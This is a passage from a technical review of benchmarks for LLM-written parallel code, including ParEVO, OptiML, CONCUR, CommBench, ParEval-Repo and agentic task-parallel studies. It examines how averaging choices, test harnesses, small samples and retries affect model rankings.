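Gemini 3 Pro's OpenMP code is 43 times as fast as the Qwen model's by arithmetic mean, but 1.6 times as fast when the extreme speedups are excluded. Code from DeepSeek-Parlay, a fine-tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters, looks 18 times as fast as Gemini 2.5 Flash's by arithmetic mean, but slower without the extreme speedups. Whether Gemini 3 Pro's Rust programs are faster than the baseline also depends on which average is used.

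Yang and colleagues prefer the arithmetic mean because it is the average speedup a user could expect from a randomly chosen task. That definition is correct, but users usually care about time saved. If a job takes 100 seconds, raising the speedup from 1 to 2 saves 50 seconds, while raising it from 1,000 to 2,000 saves 0.05 seconds. Yet the second change adds a thousand times as much to the arithmetic mean as the first.

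The geometric mean has its own problem of how to count programs that fail. GPT-5 Thinking's OpenMP speedup is 0.60 by arithmetic mean and 1.15 by geometric mean. The geometric mean of a set of positive numbers can't exceed their arithmetic mean, so the two calculations must treat failures differently.

The results for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite-Instruct suggest that the geometric mean counts each failure as a speedup of 1. The model passes only 2% of the Rust tasks, or about one problem in 59, and its arithmetic mean speedup is 0.15. One success with a speedup of 8.9 and 58 zeros would give that figure. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, but counting each failure as 1 gives 8.9^(1/59), or 1.04, which matches the published value.

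If this is the rule, failing raises a model's geometric mean whenever working programs tend to be slower than the baseline. In Rust, the 1.04 is the highest geometric mean of any model, well above the 0.69 of Gemini 3 Pro, which passes 82% of the time. A fairer comparison of two models would use only the problems both solve and report pass rates separately.

### HPC-Coder-V2 in two harnesses

In ParEVO there is no earlier score for the same model to check the strange results against. For OptiML there is. Bhattacharjee, Ping and colleagues (2026), in *OptiML*, present a system that writes CUDA programs and then speeds them up. Its code-writing part, OptiML-G, combines several existing models. The team compared it with four single models on ParEval's CUDA tasks, and two of those also have scores from the University of Maryland, where ParEval was developed:

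| Model | OptiML: CUDA, pass@1 (%) | OptiML: CUDA, pass@10 (%) | Maryland: all parallel tasks, pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptiML-G | 12.2 | 33.3 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 10.5 | 32.3 | – |
| HPC-Coder-V2 (6.7 billion parameters) | 4.7 | 14.2 | 33.3 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 2.7 | 8.8 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 2.3 | 3.3 | – |

Chaturvedi and colleagues trained the HPC-Coder-V2 models on synthetic examples of parallel code. The versions with 1.3, 6.7 and 16 billion parameters score 23.5%, 33.3% and 34.1% on ParEval's parallel tasks, and 54.7%, 67.2% and 72.8% on the serial ones. The quality of the training examples mattered, as models trained on examples written by Llama-3-70B scored up to six points higher than those trained on another model's. The number of examples mattered less, at least for MPI, where adding up to 12,000 examples did not improve the 6.7-billion-parameter model's score.

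The 33.3% in the table is an average over six parallel execution models, but a low CUDA score can't account for the difference from the 4.7% OptiML reports. Chaturvedi and colleagues report that their models always did best on serial code, then OpenMP, then CUDA and HIP, and worst on Kokkos and the two kinds of MPI. The six parallel scores must add up to about 200 points to average 33.3. Even if OpenMP and HIP both matched the serial score of 67.2, the other four would have to share more than 65 points. CUDA is the highest of those four, so its score must be at least 16%, over three times OptiML's figure.

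StarCoder2-7B's score in OptiML is also about one-sixth of its score in Maryland's results. Differences in prompts, sampling settings or code extraction could explain the gap, but the scores aren't enough to determine which did. Hardware is an unlikely cause, since both teams ran CUDA programs on Nvidia A100 processors. GPT-5.1's 10.5% is also unexplained and is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's 58% on Nvidia's CUDA problems, although those are different tasks.

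OptiML's setup seems to have nearly closed a gap between two models, whereas ParEVO's may have created one. In Maryland's results, HPC-Coder-V2 leads StarCoder2-7B by 17.4 points, which is 5.5 standard errors if the prompts are independent and 2.3 if only the 60 problems are independent. In OptiML it leads by 2.1 points, or 0.6 standard errors on 60 tasks. Nearly every program fails in OptiML's tests, which leaves little room for a difference between the models.

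OptiML-G's lead over GPT-5.1 is even less certain. The gap is 1.7 points, equivalent to one task in 60 and about 0.3 standard errors. A gap this small can't support Bhattacharjee and colleagues' inference that combining models makes the first attempt more reliable.

A second OptiML experiment shows how much the test setup can raise scores. On five CUDA programs, GPT-5.1 had a pass@1 of 40%, and HPC-Coder-V2, StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder each had 20%. The team then ran the models' programs through an optimiser that compiled and tested changes proposed by another model, GPT-5 mini. GPT-5.1's score rose to 80% and the other three rose to between 70% and 85%, with HPC-Coder-V2 now ahead. Five programs are far too few to rank the models, and GPT-5 mini contributed much to all four of the higher scores.

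### Testing the harness first

A standard error estimates how much a score would vary with another sample of tasks and attempts in the same setup. If the harness loses a model's code, it will probably lose it again on new tasks, so the gap will look just as significant. GPT-5 Thinking's 66-point deficit to Gemini 3 Pro is among the clearest differences in any ParEval results by this measure, but it may be very weak evidence of a difference in parallel programming ability.

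ParEval's 60 serial tasks could help explain why GPT-5 Thinking fails in ParEVO's setup. If the model also passed only 6% of those tasks there, parallelism could not be the main reason. If it passed nearly all of them, lost code or output limits would be a much less plausible explanation, although the text search for OpenMP could still be causing the failures.

A team can also check its harness with little extra work by running a model with a known ParEval score. If StarCoder2-7B scored 2.7% instead of about 16%, the team would have reason to inspect the harness before testing anything else. The comparison has to use the same execution models and similar prompts, since either can change a score by tens of points.

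Researchers should also report why programs fail, with separate counts for compilation errors, wrong results, timeouts, answers that contain no code, and programs that the text search rejects. The quantum-code audit did part of this by counting GPT-5's empty answers separately.

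## Newer parallel suites: concurrency, GPU communication and whole programs

ParEval's tests can miss a race condition if the threads happen to run in a harmless order. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a model checker, a tool that tries the possible orders one after another. Other recent suites test code that moves data between GPUs, or require models to write whole programs instead of single functions.

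### Trying every order of events

Suppose two threads each add 1 to a shared counter that starts at 0. Each thread reads the counter, then writes back the value plus one. The two reads and two writes can happen in six orders. In two of them, one thread finishes before the other starts, and the counter correctly ends at 2. In the other four, both threads read 0 before either writes, and the counter ends at 1.

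A thread this short often finishes before the next one has started, so an ordinary test could run the program a thousand times and get the right answer every time. A model checker controls the order in which the threads run. It runs the program one way, then goes back to the last point where a different thread could have run next and tries that instead. There are only six orders to try, so it is certain to reach one that gives the wrong answer.

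The steps of two ten-step threads can run in 184,756 different orders, and those of three such threads in more than five trillion. CONCUR's prompts therefore specify small numbers of threads and repetitions. For each problem, Huang and colleagues ran the checker, Java Pathfinder, on a reference solution and recorded the number of steps in its longest path. They let the checker follow a model's program for up to ten times that many steps, within a time limit, so a clean result means that it found no bug within those bounds.

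Pathfinder also reports a race whenever threads access a shared variable in conflicting ways without synchronisation, even if the final result is right. It detects deadlocks and unhandled errors too. Huang and colleagues added a rule that a program fails if it never starts a second thread.

The benchmark has 115 problems, 43 of them from a textbook on concurrent programming in Java. The other 72 are variants of the textbook problems, three for each of 24 problems. A Gemini model wrote the variants, and the team checked them by hand before deciding which to keep.

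### What separates models on CONCUR

Huang and colleagues tested 23 models and published the results in March 2026. These are seven of them, with the number of first attempts that failed to compile and the number of races and deadlocks that the checker found:

| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@3 (%) | Compilation errors | Races and deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4 | 91.3 | 2 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.8 | 79.1 | 1 | 12 |
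| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1 | 73.9 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 82.6 | 11 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 49.6 | 61.7 | 41 | 9 |
| OpenCoder (8 billion) | 31.3 | 67.0 | 43 | 3 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 2.6 | 12.2 | 103 | 2 |

The pass@1 scores span 75 points, or about 18 standard errors. Without correction for multiple comparisons, an unpaired test separates 186 of the 253 pairs of models, but none that are adjacent in the ranking. GPT-5 leads Claude Opus 4.1 by 9.6 points, which is only 1.6 standard errors.

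These figures treat all 115 problems as independent. If the four versions of a problem always passed or failed together, the set would count as only about 33 independent problems. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o would then fall from 2.9 standard errors to 1.5.

With three attempts per problem instead of one, Claude Opus 4.1 solves 13 more problems and GPT-4o solves 26 more. This puts GPT-4o ahead, though the difference between the two is not statistically significant with either one attempt or three. OpenCoder rises from twelfth place to fifth. Its pass@1 is 31.3%, so it would solve 67.6% of the problems in three independent attempts if all of them were equally hard for it. It solves 67.0%, so its failures are spread almost at random over the problems. The same calculation gives 97% for Claude Opus 4.1, which solves only 79.1%, so it tends to fail the same problems repeatedly.

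The checker may be responsible for some of those repeated failures. Pathfinder stopped early, for example because it ran out of resources, in 15 of Claude Opus 4.1's 37 failures at pass@1 and in four of GPT-5's. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such programs may be correct but count them as failures because the checker did finish on the reference solutions. If all of them were correct, GPT-5 would lose its lead, since both models would have solved 93 problems.

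The checker's error counts also suggest that concurrency does not explain the spread in scores. The top five models have between 8 and 12 races and deadlocks each, but their compilation errors range from 0 to 41. Llama 3.3 fails more problems because of invalid Java than for all other reasons combined. These counts need some caution because the published table contains mistakes, such as listing 123 compilation errors for one model on only 115 problems.

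Pathfinder doesn't compare a program's output with a correct answer, so a program can pass without doing what the prompt asked. To see how much this matters, Huang and colleagues inspected 115 of the 829 programs that passed and confirmed 106 of them, a precision of 92% (95% interval about 86 to 96%). In one of the other nine, two threads were supposed to share an object that tracked a server's status, but each created its own, so the threads never interacted and no concurrency bug could arise between them.

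False passes at that rate could affect close comparisons. If 8% of GPT-5's passes were false and none of Claude Opus 4.1's were, GPT-5's lead would shrink from eleven problems to four. The paper also describes the 92% as recall, the share of correct programs that the method accepts. The inspection can't measure recall, because the team looked only at programs that had passed.

### GPU communication

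Training a large language model takes many GPUs, which constantly exchange partial results. In one common operation, each GPU starts with its own list of numbers and ends up with the sum of all the lists. *CommBench* (Ma, Li and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether models can write code for such exchanges. Its 101 tasks include 32 operations that involve a whole group of GPUs, 16 transfers between pairs, and 19 programs that combine communication with calculation.

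The model fills in marked gaps in a source file. A hidden script then compiles the file and runs it on real multi-GPU machines with randomised tests. The harness rejects any answer that changes code outside the gaps, and it compares the program's speed with that of an expert's solution. Each model had one attempt per task:

| Model | Tasks passed | Pass rate (%) | Correct and fast (%) | Speed relative to the expert's code |
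|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 57.4 | 30.7 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 | 36.6 | 25.7 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34 | 33.7 | 20.8 | 0.84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 31 | 30.7 | 18.8 | 0.90 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30 | 29.7 | 17.8 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 27 | 26.7 | 15.8 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20 | 19.8 | 12.9 | 1.00 |

"Correct and fast" means the program passes and runs at least 95% as fast as the expert's. The last column is a geometric mean over the tasks the model passed.

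GPT-5.5 has the highest pass rate. It leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 21 tasks, or 3.0 standard errors without pairing, and its leads over all six other models remain significant after Holm's correction. Second and sixth place are ten tasks apart, or 1.5 standard errors, so the test doesn't separate any of the five models in second to sixth place. DeepSeek V4 Pro is significantly behind Gemini and Claude before the correction but not after it.

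GPT-5.5's lead may reflect knowledge of one library more than general skill. ThunderKittens, a research library for writing GPU code, accounts for 24 of the 101 tasks. GPT-5.5 solves 13 of these (54%) and DeepSeek solves none. Ma and colleagues report that only GPT-5.5 has meaningful coverage of the specialised libraries. In the extreme case that Gemini also solved none of the 24, GPT-5.5 would lead by 45 to 37 on the other 77 tasks, a gap of only 1.3 standard errors.

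One of the ThunderKittens tasks may test little besides knowledge of the library. It asks for two functions of under ten lines each, consisting of calls to the library. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 passed. Code from Gemini and Kimi failed to compile because both left out the same prefix before a type's name, and the other three models also used the library incorrectly. On a harder task with another niche library, MSCCL++, none of the seven models produced code that compiled, so the task doesn't show which is better.

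The models also ran with different reasoning settings. Gemini used high effort, GPT-5.5 used medium, and Qwen3.7-Max had reasoning switched off to avoid timeouts. Even at medium effort, GPT-5.5 cost $1.91 per task, compared with $0.26 for Gemini and $0.21 for Claude.

Ma and colleagues therefore ran the top three models again on roughly equal budgets. GPT-5.5 kept its single attempt, while the cheaper models could correct and tune their code over several rounds, using error messages and timings from the previous round. Gemini passed 66.3% of the tasks, Claude 61.4% and GPT-5.5 57.4%. Neither lead over GPT-5.5 is significant, at 1.3 standard errors for Gemini and 0.6 for Claude. This comparison is useful to someone with a fixed budget, but it doesn't show which model is best at the tasks, because GPT-5.5 would probably also have improved with more rounds.

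### Correct code and fast code

CommBench's ranking of models by speed is nearly the reverse of its ranking by correctness (rank correlation −0.96). GPT-5.5 is first in one ranking and last in the other.

A model's average speed covers only the tasks it passed, so GPT-5.5's average doesn't mean that it writes slower code than the others. A model that passes more tasks is also timed on harder ones, where matching an expert's speed is difficult. Of the 51 GPT-5.5 programs with usable timings, eight were more than 40% slower than the expert's, all on tasks of medium or high difficulty. DeepSeek may have failed those tasks, in which case they didn't lower its average. As with ParEVO's speedups, a fair comparison would use only tasks that both models solved.

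The share of tasks that are both correct and fast by an expert's standard avoids this problem, because every model is scored on all 101 tasks. GPT-5.5 still ranks first by this measure, but its lead over Gemini, which was the benchmark's clearest separation, shrinks from 21 tasks for correctness alone to 5. That is 0.8 standard errors, too small to separate the two models.

Ma and colleagues rank the models by multiplying the pass rate by the average speed. This gives GPT-5.5 0.47 and Gemini 0.31, a gap that comes entirely from the pass rate. A model's score can even fall when it solves an additional task, because very slow code can lower the average speed by more than the pass rate rises.

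Models also differ more in correctness than in speed on CodegenBench, the set of linear algebra routines and supercomputer tasks mentioned earlier. On 106 routines for an Intel processor, the pass@1 scores of nine models range from 28% for Qwen 3.5 Plus to 74% for Claude Opus 4.7, a gap of 7.5 standard errors by the one-attempt formula. The share of each model's correct programs that beat the expert library ranges only from 46% to 62%, a gap of about 1.7 standard errors even though it compares the two most extreme of the nine models. Claude Opus 4.7 is correct most often, but three Claude and DeepSeek models and one Qwen model beat the library with a larger share of their correct programs.

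CodegenBench separates Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Claude Opus 4.7 on China's Sunway supercomputer but not on an Intel processor. Sonnet is only 4 points behind Opus on the Intel routines. Sunway's processors have their own design and little public documentation, and on 20 tasks for them Sonnet scores 6% and Opus scores 48%. That gap is 3.4 standard errors, despite the small sample. On the same 20 tasks for the better-documented Kunpeng processor, the gap is 15 points, or one standard error, so the difference seems to be specific to Sunway.

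But the Sunway tasks can't separate the four weakest of the nine models, which all score zero. Li and colleagues warn that 20 tasks may be too few to represent the work people do on these machines, and that five attempts per task may be too few for a precise pass rate.

### Whole programs

Moving a scientific program to a new supercomputer means translating all of it, which raises problems that never arise with single functions. *ParEval-Repo* (Davis, Khillan and colleagues, 2025) tests how models handle these problems on six programs, from nanoXOR, a 109-line toy, to llm.c, a 3,039-line program that trains a language model. The model must translate them from CUDA to OpenMP for GPUs, from CUDA to Kokkos, or from OpenMP for CPUs to OpenMP for GPUs. The third translation applies to only four of the programs, so there are 16 tasks in total.

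To translate a whole program, the model must also update the build system, the files that list what to compile and with which settings and libraries. ParEval's harness handles this for single functions. A translation from CUDA to OpenMP needs different compiler settings, and one to Kokkos usually needs an entirely different build file. The model must also keep the program's files consistent with each other. If it renames `computeWithCuda()` to `computeWithOpenMP()` in one file, it must update every file that calls the function.

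Davis and colleagues scored each answer twice, once with their own hand-written build file and once with the model's, to separate these problems from the translation itself. A translation passes if it compiles, gives the right results on the program's own tests and runs on the GPU. The five models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Llama 3.3 and QwQ-32B, released between May 2024 and April 2025. They consistently scored much lower when they had to write the build files. Common errors included faulty settings for Kokkos builds, names that were used but never defined, and functions whose arguments didn't match between files.

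No model passed any program larger than the 133-line microXOR. They all failed on the 2,449-line XSBench, even though public translations of it exist and the models may have seen them in training. The three largest programs therefore did not separate the models.

The three small programs offer little more, because they all do the same calculation, updating every cell of a grid from its four neighbours. Any ranking of the five models would rest on that one small calculation. The programs differ only in how many files hold the code, but the results vary in ways that difficulty can't explain. With human-written build files, Llama 3.3 translated the middle program from CUDA to OpenMP 76% of the time but the simplest one only 20%.

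The tools around a model can also cause failures that better code from the model wouldn't prevent. Davis and colleagues tried SWE-agent, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands, and found that it replaces tabs with spaces. This breaks Makefiles, a common type of build file that uses tabs as part of its syntax.

More recent agents do much better. *ParaCodex* (Kaplan, Bitan and colleagues, 2026) used a small coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, that could compile, test and time its own programs. The agent translated four ParEval tasks from CUDA to OpenMP, scored in the same two ways. With ready-made build files, all four translations passed every time. When the agent also had to write those files, two still passed every time and a third passed 80% of the time. The paper's main contribution is a sequence of instructions for analysing, translating and tuning a program, but an ordinary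 agent with the same model did nearly as well on these tasks. Build files thus seem to be a much smaller obstacle than they were in 2025, although four tasks are too few to say how much smaller.

If so, whole-program benchmarks may need larger programs to stay difficult. In *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), which tests the modernisation of ordinary software rather than parallel code, four agent setups passed an average of 91.3% of the tests for projects under 10,000 lines and 15.3% for projects over 50,000. Even the largest program in ParEval-Repo is well under 10,000 lines. Length alone therefore no longer explains a score of zero on a program of 3,000 lines, though parallel code may be harder at any size.

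On another set of programs, Kaplan and colleagues also found that 2 of 23 translations compiled and gave the right results but did the main calculation on the ordinary processor instead of the GPU. To catch such cases, *More with Less* (Shen, Xu and Zhang, 2026) uses a language model to review translations that have already compiled and run successfully. The paper's translation agent beat an older system in all 18 combinations of three models and six translation directions. The software around the model therefore affects scores on these tasks too, which makes it hard to compare models that different teams tested with different agents.

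Speed results for whole programs are no more stable than those for single functions. The January 2026 preprint of *ParaCodex*, by Kaplan and colleagues, reported that the agent's code was on average 5.1 times as fast as the reference code on Rodinia, a set of small scientific applications, on an Nvidia RTX 4060. The conference version (2026) gives a figure of 1.1 times for the same suite and type of card.

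### When models can compile and try again

Agents that test their own code might bring models closer together, since a weak model can fix its mistakes. Bantel, Roth and colleagues examined this with five openly available models in *Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?* (November 2026). Each model wrote seven programs, including a matrix multiplication and two matrix factorisations, first as sequential code and then with four systems for task-based parallelism: OpenMP, HPX, StarPU and the little-known TTG. The group's earlier study of prompt forms also included OpenMP and HPX.

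The models worked as agents for up to two hours per program and could read files, compile, and test their code on a small example. Bantel and colleagues then ran each finished program on new, much larger inputs with 1 to 64 threads and accepted it only if the result was correct at every thread count. They used ordinary tests rather than a model checker, so they could still miss a rare race condition.

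Five models each attempted 35 programs. Qwen3.8-27B got 30 right, and Ornith-1.5-35B and Qwen3.6-35B each got 29. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B got six right, and its 4-billion-parameter version got none. The 23-program gap between the third and fourth models is far too large to be due to chance.

Bantel and colleagues trace that gap to how the models used their tools. The three strong models typically compiled a program four to seven times per session. The larger Nemotron model ended 29 of its 35 sessions without compiling anything, and the smaller one usually stopped after reading a single file. Across all five models, 90 of the 108 programs that an agent compiled at least once passed the tests, compared with 5 of the 67 that it never compiled. Some of that difference must come from the models themselves, since the ones that compile their code may also write it better. The experiment didn't test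 any model without tools, so it can't show how much the tools added.

CommBench shows the effect of retries more clearly because its harness compiles every answer and returns the errors, whether or not the model would have asked for them. Over five rounds, DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 20 solved tasks to 42, more than Gemini had solved in a single round. Gemini improved even more with several rounds, and its lead grew from 17 tasks to 25, though this comparison is rough because the two models had different numbers of rounds. DeepSeek's gains came mostly on widely used libraries. It still solved none of the MSCCL++ tasks and only 4% of the ThunderKittens tasks, because an error message can show that a function doesn't exist but not which one to use instead.

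In the finite element experiment described earlier, by contrast, tools narrowed the gap between the best and worst models. Whether retries narrow the gap therefore seems to depend on why the weaker models fail. Feedback helps with mistakes a model can fix once it sees them, but does little for a model that lacks the necessary knowledge or never runs the compiler.

Two of the three strong models in Bantel and colleagues' study, Qwen3.8 and Qwen3.6, each passed the tests on 23 of 28 programs, leaving out the sequential versions. But seven of Qwen3.6's passing programs contain no parallelism. Some use a plain sequential loop, and others submit the entire calculation to StarPU as a single task. Without those seven, Qwen3.6 has 16 correct programs to Qwen3.8's 23. That gap is 2.1 standard errors if all 28 programs are independent, but only 1.1 if the four versions of each problem always pass or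 fail together.

Qwen3.8 and Ornith also led on speed. Bantel and colleagues found 18 correct programs for matrix multiplication, factorisation and equation solving that took at most twice as long as an expert library on 32 processor cores, and these two models wrote all of them. Qwen3.8's programs beat the library's best time on three of the four problems. For example, one multiplied two matrices in 0.159 seconds, compared with 0.176 for the library.

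How much faster a program gets with more threads, known as its scaling, is a less reliable guide. Qwen3.6's programs for estimating π scale almost perfectly, but they take about ten times as long per step as the other models' versions. Slow code has more work to divide among the threads, so the fixed time spent managing them matters less. ParEval's speedup metric avoids this problem because it uses the same baseline for every program.

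Bantel and colleagues combine correctness and scaling into one score, which is 0.67 for Qwen3.8, 0.64 for Ornith and 0.43 for Qwen3.6. Qwen3.6 scores lower mostly because its seven sequential programs count as failures, so checking for parallelism separated it from the other two more than measuring scaling did. Neither check separates Qwen3.8 from Ornith; their scores on seven problems are too close to rank.
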